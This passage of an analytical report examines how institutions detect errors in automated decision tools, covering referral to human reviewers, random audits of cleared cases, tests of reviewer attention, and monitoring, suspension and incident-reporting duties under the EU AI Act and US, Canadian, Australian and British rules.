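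Later methods, such as the one in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), train the tool and its referral rule around a particular expert. This requires data on that expert's mistakes, which many offices don't have. The data may become outdated when experienced staff leave. Madras and colleagues had trouble finding real decisions to test their method on, so they partly simulated the human decision-makers.

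### Eleven insurance appeals

A tool can base referrals on more than a single confidence score. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested a system called Cognitive Core on appeals against a health insurer's refusals to approve treatments such as neck surgery. Cognitive Core uses a language model to gather evidence, check the rules, draft a decision and then argue against the draft. A final step reviews the record of these steps and either lets the decision go ahead, with spot checks on 10% of such cases, or holds it until a person approves it.

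The system could uphold the insurer's refusal, overturn all or part of it, or send the case back because the refusal notice was defective. Seck selected 11 of 26 cases to balance these outcomes and include known difficulties. Seck compared the system with two ways of prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. ReAct reached a decision in a single call, while Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan first and followed it in a second call.

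Seck's totals do not match the paper's own case-by-case results, so the table gives both.

| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, reported total | 10 (91%) | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |
| Correct decisions, counted case by case | 9 (82%) | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| Errors with no flag, reported total | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Errors with no flag, counted case by case | 0 | 6 | 7 |

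Cognitive Core did best on either count, and it held both of its wrong decisions for a person to review. The other two methods upheld none of the three refusals that should have stood. In one of those cases, Plan-and-Solve correctly noted that the patient did not meet the criteria but overturned the refusal anyway, an error that a patient has no reason to report.

The result for unflagged errors is less impressive than it looks because Cognitive Core held six or seven of the 11 cases for people to decide (the paper's text and table disagree). Holding cases at random would have caught both errors 27% of the time with six cases, or 38% with seven. As Seck describes them, the other methods' prompts offered four possible rulings and no way to refer a case to a person, so all their errors went unflagged. A fairer test would let every method refer the same number of cases and compare the errors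 among the rest.

Seck also designed the system and selected the test cases, and acknowledges that 11 cases in one field are too few for reliable accuracy figures. The experiment illustrates well how to count unflagged errors, but it is weak evidence that this system would prevent them in an insurer's office.

### Errors among the cleared cases

Seck had a correct answer for every case. Institutions usually have only one-sided feedback, and *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this can mislead them. The simulated software screens alerts about people and companies in credit applications. Staff review every case it flags but audit only 5% of the cases it clears. Regulators then narrow the rule, so the old settings flag too many people. A second program proposes new settings and adopts any that reduce the number of errors staff can see.

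In one scenario, the share of wrongly flagged cases fell from 36.9% to 2.0%, but the share of cases that the software should have flagged but didn't rose from 1.8% to an average of 79.7%. The table gives these rates as numbers of errors among the 3,450 alerts in the final test.

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 820 | 44 |
| Wrongly cleared | 22 | 978 |
| Errors that staff would see | 821 | 93 |
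| All errors | 842 | 1,022 |

Visible errors fell by 89% while the true total rose by 21%. The program had mostly learned to stop flagging people.

The 5% audit contained the evidence needed to notice this. Staff would have found about 49 wrongly cleared cases. They checked one cleared case in 20, so each error they found represents about 20 in total, which gives an estimate of 980, very close to the true number. The mistake was to give an error found in a 5% sample the same weight as one found in a full review.

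As a remedy, Akhtyamov suggests testing each proposed change on past cases with known answers before adopting it. With this test, the share of missed cases stayed at 1.8%. The known answers had to reflect the new rule, because a test that used the old answers rejected every change, including the correct ones. These results depend on assumptions about how often staff check each kind of case, and the simulated software follows fixed rules with some random errors, so the figures do not predict how often a real credit screen would fail this way.

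### Random audits

A random audit of the cases the tool cleared can reveal hidden errors if it covers enough of them. If a share p of those cases is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of cases are wrong, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). If errors are rarer, a larger sample is needed for the same chance of finding one.

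| Share of cleared cases that are wrong | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Cognitive Core let through at most five cases in Seck's test, all correct. That is too few to estimate its error rate on such cases precisely. By the same formula, a system with a true error rate of 45% on these cases would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time.

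In the office with 1,000 reviews a month, auditing 149 cleared cases would take 15% of the team's time. If the team makes room by skipping 149 of the cases marked as having a 15% chance of error, about 22 more errors go out, while the audit finds three or four. The office therefore lets through about 19 more errors a month to learn whether its tool still works. It could reduce that number by auditing less often once the results have been stable for a while.

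Finding one error in a sample does not show how common errors are. Auditing each confidence level separately is a good way to check calibration. Suppose again that the cases marked 5% are really wrong 12% of the time. If the office audited 149 cases from everything the tool cleared, it would expect to find about seven errors, compared with three or four if the scores were right. That difference could easily be chance. If it took all 149 from the group marked 5%, it would expect about 18 errors instead of seven, which is a much clearer sign that the scores are wrong.

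Random audits are particularly important if the tool learns from reviewers' decisions. Saketos and colleagues warn that a few lucky results can make a confidence level look safe, so the tool stops referring cases at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by treating each confidence level as unsafe until enough reviews have come back. In their tests on medical questions, trusting the models' scores led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as using the best version of the algorithm.

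The formula is valid only if auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, the office needs 213 cases instead of 149. If their checklist contains the same mistake as the software, as it did with Australia's job-seeker penalties, they will miss that mistake however many cases they check.

### Checking the reviewers

Referral also fails if reviewers approve whatever the tool suggests. This may be automation bias, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can also be a rational response to a long queue. In their model, each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so reviewers save their attention for the riskiest cases. In one illustration, when risky cases become more common and the queue gets longer, reviewers go from ignoring cases with less than an 11% risk of error to ignoring those with less than a 33% risk.

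An office can test whether reviewers catch the tool's errors by adding cases with known answers to the queue. Some should carry a wrong recommendation from the tool and others a correct one, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If reviewers correct 45 of 60 wrong recommendations, they are catching about 75% of errors. The test cases have to look like ordinary work, and the office must ensure that none leads to a real payment or penalty. Reporting results only for the whole team would be sensible, because staff who fear punishment may focus on spotting the tests. Allegheny County could have used a test like this before launching its tool to learn how its call screeners would handle wrong scores.

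The office should also track how many cases are in the queue, how long they wait, and how often reviewers reverse the tool's recommendation. These measures are most useful together. In the example, reviewers should reverse about 225 of the 1,000 referred cases. If reversals fall to 100 while the queue grows, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. The office can use the known-answer cases to find out which explanation is right.

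Average handling time is a poor substitute for these measures. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average time staff spend on a case from 60 minutes to 51. But a few errors get past review and come back as very long repair jobs, so cases wait longer than before unless the team was already using more than 76% of its capacity.

### Evidence from breast screening

There is little field evidence that referral improves decisions. The largest study here, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. The tool marked scans as normal when its confidence was high and left uncertain ones to radiologists. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the tool rated it highly suspicious, the tool displayed a warning to look again.

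Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. With the tool, they also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The tool's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although radiologists rejected about half of the warnings they saw.

This is encouraging, but radiologists chose when to use the tool, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the tool. Radiologists also still read every scan, including those the software marked normal, so the study did not test the effect of leaving those scans unread. The researchers estimate that doing so would have kept most of the gain in detection, but they calculated this from the same data.

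The radiologists may also have shown automation bias. Among scans that the tool rated normal, radiologists who could see the rating found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, compared with 2.3 among those who could not. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers and are unadjusted, so the difference may be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read with the tool.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to benefit offices or courts, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer fairly quickly, whereas a disputed benefit decision may take years to settle. The effect on workload may apply more widely. Kelly and colleagues estimated from past scans that replacing the second of two human readers with their tool would cut total reading time by 32%. But disagreements between the tool and the remaining reader would go to a panel, which would have 60% more scans to read.

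## Legal duties to monitor, report and suspend

Benefit offices that audit cleared cases at random, or add test cases to their reviewers' queues, usually do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory and require offices to suspend any tool they have reason to think is putting people at risk. But these duties will not apply to benefit offices until December 2027 at the earliest, and they would cover few of the benefit failures described so far.

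The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI. This category includes tools that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The supplier of a tool and the institution that uses it have different duties. A public authority that develops a tool and puts it into service under its own name has both sets of duties, because it is also the supplier under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

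### One error, from caseworker to regulator

Suppose a city office that pays housing benefit buys a machine-learning tool to score claims for undeclared income. Staff suspend the highest-scoring claims while they investigate. On 1 March a feed of wage data changes format, and the tool starts treating people paid weekly as if they had several jobs. It wrongly flags 100 claims a week. A caseworker notices the problem on 15 March.

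Article 14 requires the supplier to design the tool so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to spot anomalies, reverse the tool's output and halt the tool with a stop button or similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to give this job to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". These duties make it more likely that someone will recognise the strange scores, and they let the caseworker override them. But the office remains free to organise its own staff, so it could let caseworkers override single claims and allow only the director to switch off the tool. Neither article specifies how the caseworker's doubt should reach the director, a step that took 105 days in New Zealand.

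Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the tool according to the supplier's instructions. If the office controls the wage feed, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, which should prompt someone to check the feed when its format changes. The office must tell claimants that it uses the tool on them, so they at least know what to complain about. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum too short to cover a fault like the one in Allegheny County, where wrong scores appeared for more than two years.

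The strongest duty in Article 26 is the duty to suspend. If the office has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool's use. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. The office must therefore act on much less than proof. Under such a rule, Australia's employment department would have found it hard to justify waiting almost ten months for firm legal advice.

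The words "used as instructed" may exclude faults in how staff use a system from the duty to suspend. Britain's tax authority had such a fault when it moved its employment check to the end of the process, because the problem lay in how staff used the flight data. An office that skipped a check required by its supplier would breach its duty to follow the instructions, but the duty to suspend might not apply.

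Article 72 requires the supplier to plan how it will monitor the tool and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including data from the offices that use it. This lets the supplier pool alerts that no single customer could interpret. If three cities each report a few odd flags among weekly-paid workers, the supplier can see that the flags have a common cause. But the supplier still depends on what the cities send, and it has a commercial reason to describe a fault as a local problem.

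Finally, Article 73 requires the supplier to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority. The office must tell the supplier about the incident immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). If the supplier does not answer within 24 hours, the office takes over the supplier's reporting duties. The report's deadline depends on the harm, and the first report may be incomplete.

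| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days after the supplier or office becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that also breaches people's rights across several EU countries | 2 days |

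The supplier must then investigate and correct the fault. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and to notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them.

In the housing example, 22 days could pass between someone becoming aware of a serious incident and the regulator's response, and the tool would wrongly flag about 300 more people in that time unless the office had already suspended it. The period before awareness could be much longer. If the director hears of the problem only on 30 June, the tool will already have flagged about 1,700 people. Article 73 does not specify whether the office becomes aware when the caseworker does or only when the director does. The report could be due by 30 March if the caseworker's knowledge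 counts, but otherwise the office misses no deadline while its director is unaware of the problem.

### Which errors count as serious

The housing error caused no death or physical damage, so it would probably be reportable only if it breached EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Under the Commission's draft, suppliers would report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The draft's examples include a recruitment tool that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, and a credit score that excludes certain neighbourhoods. The housing error is therefore much more likely to be reportable if most of the weekly-paid workers belong to an ethnic minority than if they are a cross-section of the city.

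This test is poorly suited to harm spread thinly over many people. If a fault underpays 40,000 people by €12 a month, together they lose €480,000 a month, but each person's loss may be too small to count as significant interference. The test is also poorly suited to a fault that makes three families homeless, because the harm is grave but not large in scale.

The Commission reasonably wants to spare regulators reports that need no action. A regulator with too many reports could end up like Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which left half of its earnings alerts unread. But filtering out such reports also removes the small, similar ones that might have revealed a pattern.

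The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to the standard the supplier stated. New Zealand's ministry could have argued that suspending pensioners' heating payments was neither, because the software had applied the law as written.

More basically, the Act covers only AI. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging, Australia's penalty software and New Zealand's benefit reviews all followed fixed rules, so a European office could repeat any of those three failures without having to report it under the Act. Allegheny County's risk score and Epic's sepsis model are closer to what the Act's drafters had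 in mind. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches, because separate rules cover physical harm.

A supplier may also conclude that its tool is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only does preparatory work. The supplier must document this assessment and register the tool. Tools that profile people cannot be exempted this way, so the supplier in the housing example could not use the exemption.

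Gaps in the reporting duty also matter outside public services. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### The dates now in force

The European Union's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed most of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

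| Duty | Applies to a benefit tool from |
|---|---|
| Human oversight, monitoring by the office, and suspension (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier's monitoring plan and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |
| All of these, for a tool that a public authority already used before December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

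Articles 72 and 73 have two dates because lawmakers did not postpone them directly. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not take effect until December 2027 for benefit tools and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The most natural reading is that an office with a faulty tool today has no duty under the Act to report it. An office that starts using a tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it could avoid the duties in both articles for almost three more years.

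The supporting documents are late too. The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 changes. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems, and the first of these appeared only in October 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)). The amending law also replaced the planned compulsory template for suppliers' monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. This gives suppliers more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but regulators will find it harder to compare plans.

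### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office set similar duties for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis for decisions" with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) lists the main requirements: agencies must test a tool and assess its impact before using it, monitor it afterwards, train staff, oversee the tool, and offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal. They must also seek feedback from users and the public.

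An agency must have a plan to suspend a high-impact tool that performs poorly until it has fixed the problem. If it cannot reduce the risk adequately, it must stop using the tool altogether. In the housing example, feedback and appeals would give claimants more ways to raise an alert, and the director would have to act once the problem was clear. But the alert would stay inside the agency that runs the tool, because the memorandum has no equivalent of the EU's 15-day report to an outside regulator. Like the AI Act, the memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

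An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and publish them with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Waiving monitoring removes a source of alerts, but outsiders can use the published waivers to see which tools to watch.

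Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they complied. Most of the public evidence is in their annual inventories of AI tools. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate entry for each high-impact use. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency requirements.

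The reach of these duties also depends on which tools an agency considers high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). An agency can argue that a tool is not "a principal basis" for a decision if an official makes the final choice, even when the official has little evidence besides the tool's output, as in Britain's child benefit suspensions.

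Staffing is another constraint. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The rules require human oversight only for high-impact tools, so this does not prove that the department broke them. But an agency without enough people to review a tool's decisions will struggle to comply, whatever it writes in its inventory.

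### Canada, Australia and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, and the government last revised it in June 2025. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software with fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian system like Robodebt. Departments must publish an assessment of each system's likely impact, monitor its results on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision. For systems with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision. Scheduled monitoring can produce alerts without a complaint. As in the US, though, those alerts go to the department that runs the system, and the directive is an internal government policy, not an act of Parliament.

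Australia plans a law on automated decisions in response to Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework and a body empowered to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations in November 2023 and began consulting on the framework a year later. An outside auditor would be valuable because it could find failures in decisions that nobody had challenged. How much it sped up an agency's response would depend on whether it could order the agency to stop.

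Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as introduced in September 2025, would require officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and would make serious breaches a crime. It is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people and the false police accounts that followed. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's remaining stages in the House of Commons because of a dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services.

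A duty of candour could help an existing warning reach someone with authority, but it would not produce the warning. A criminal penalty for breaching it might have made Australian officials more forthcoming with the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and his report might then have helped to end the scheme instead of helping officials defend it. The duty would have been less useful in New Zealand, where staff answered questions accurately and nobody had opened an investigation.

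### The case for legal duties, and the objections

A caseworker cannot learn whom to call from general principles such as fairness and accountability. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes the American memoranda as "intermediate instruments", which turn such principles into structures and procedures. A legal duty to suspend can also make waiting feel riskier to a manager than acting. Without that duty, a manager who suspends a tool on suspicion may have to explain missed targets and a growing backlog, while one who waits for certainty can usually say that the advice was unclear.

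The most common objection to these duties is their cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only allowed more time. The EU has conceded that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. But some of these duties cost much less than others, and the objection is stronger against lengthy assessments that a supplier writes once and nobody reads again than against random audits. If a review costs £40, a random audit of 149 cleared cases costs about £6,000, and it may reveal errors that documentation would not.

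A more serious problem is that reporting duties can make institutions defensive. If a duty begins only when an institution becomes aware of a fault, its staff can have a reason not to find out. The head of Australia's Department of Human Services stopped a request for legal advice on Robodebt for much the same reason, and a reporting deadline would have made the advice even riskier to request. Other institutions may report every trivial fault to protect themselves, which would leave the regulator with a backlog. Duties to test on a fixed schedule avoid much of this defensiveness, since they apply whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

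Most of these duties also rely on institutions to report on themselves. Human Services already had a duty to tell the tribunal about earlier Robodebt rulings, and did not meet it. Staff may fail to report even when they have nothing to hide. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff did not recognise them as reportable. The AI Act also lets each EU country decide how far its regulators can fine public authorities, so a benefit office that ignores its duties may face no fine.

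There is no good evidence yet that any of these measures has shortened detection time. The EU's duties do not yet apply to benefit tools, Australia's law is only planned, and the British bill was not written to detect software faults. The American and Canadian rules have produced inventories and impact assessments, which can show that an agency has a monitoring process but not how quickly that process finds faults.

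A rise in incident reports after December 2027 could mean that offices are noticing more faults or that their tools are failing more often, so counting reports will not settle the question either. Regulators could measure detection time directly if each report gave the dates when the harm began, when a staff member first noticed it, and when someone with the power to stop the tool found out.
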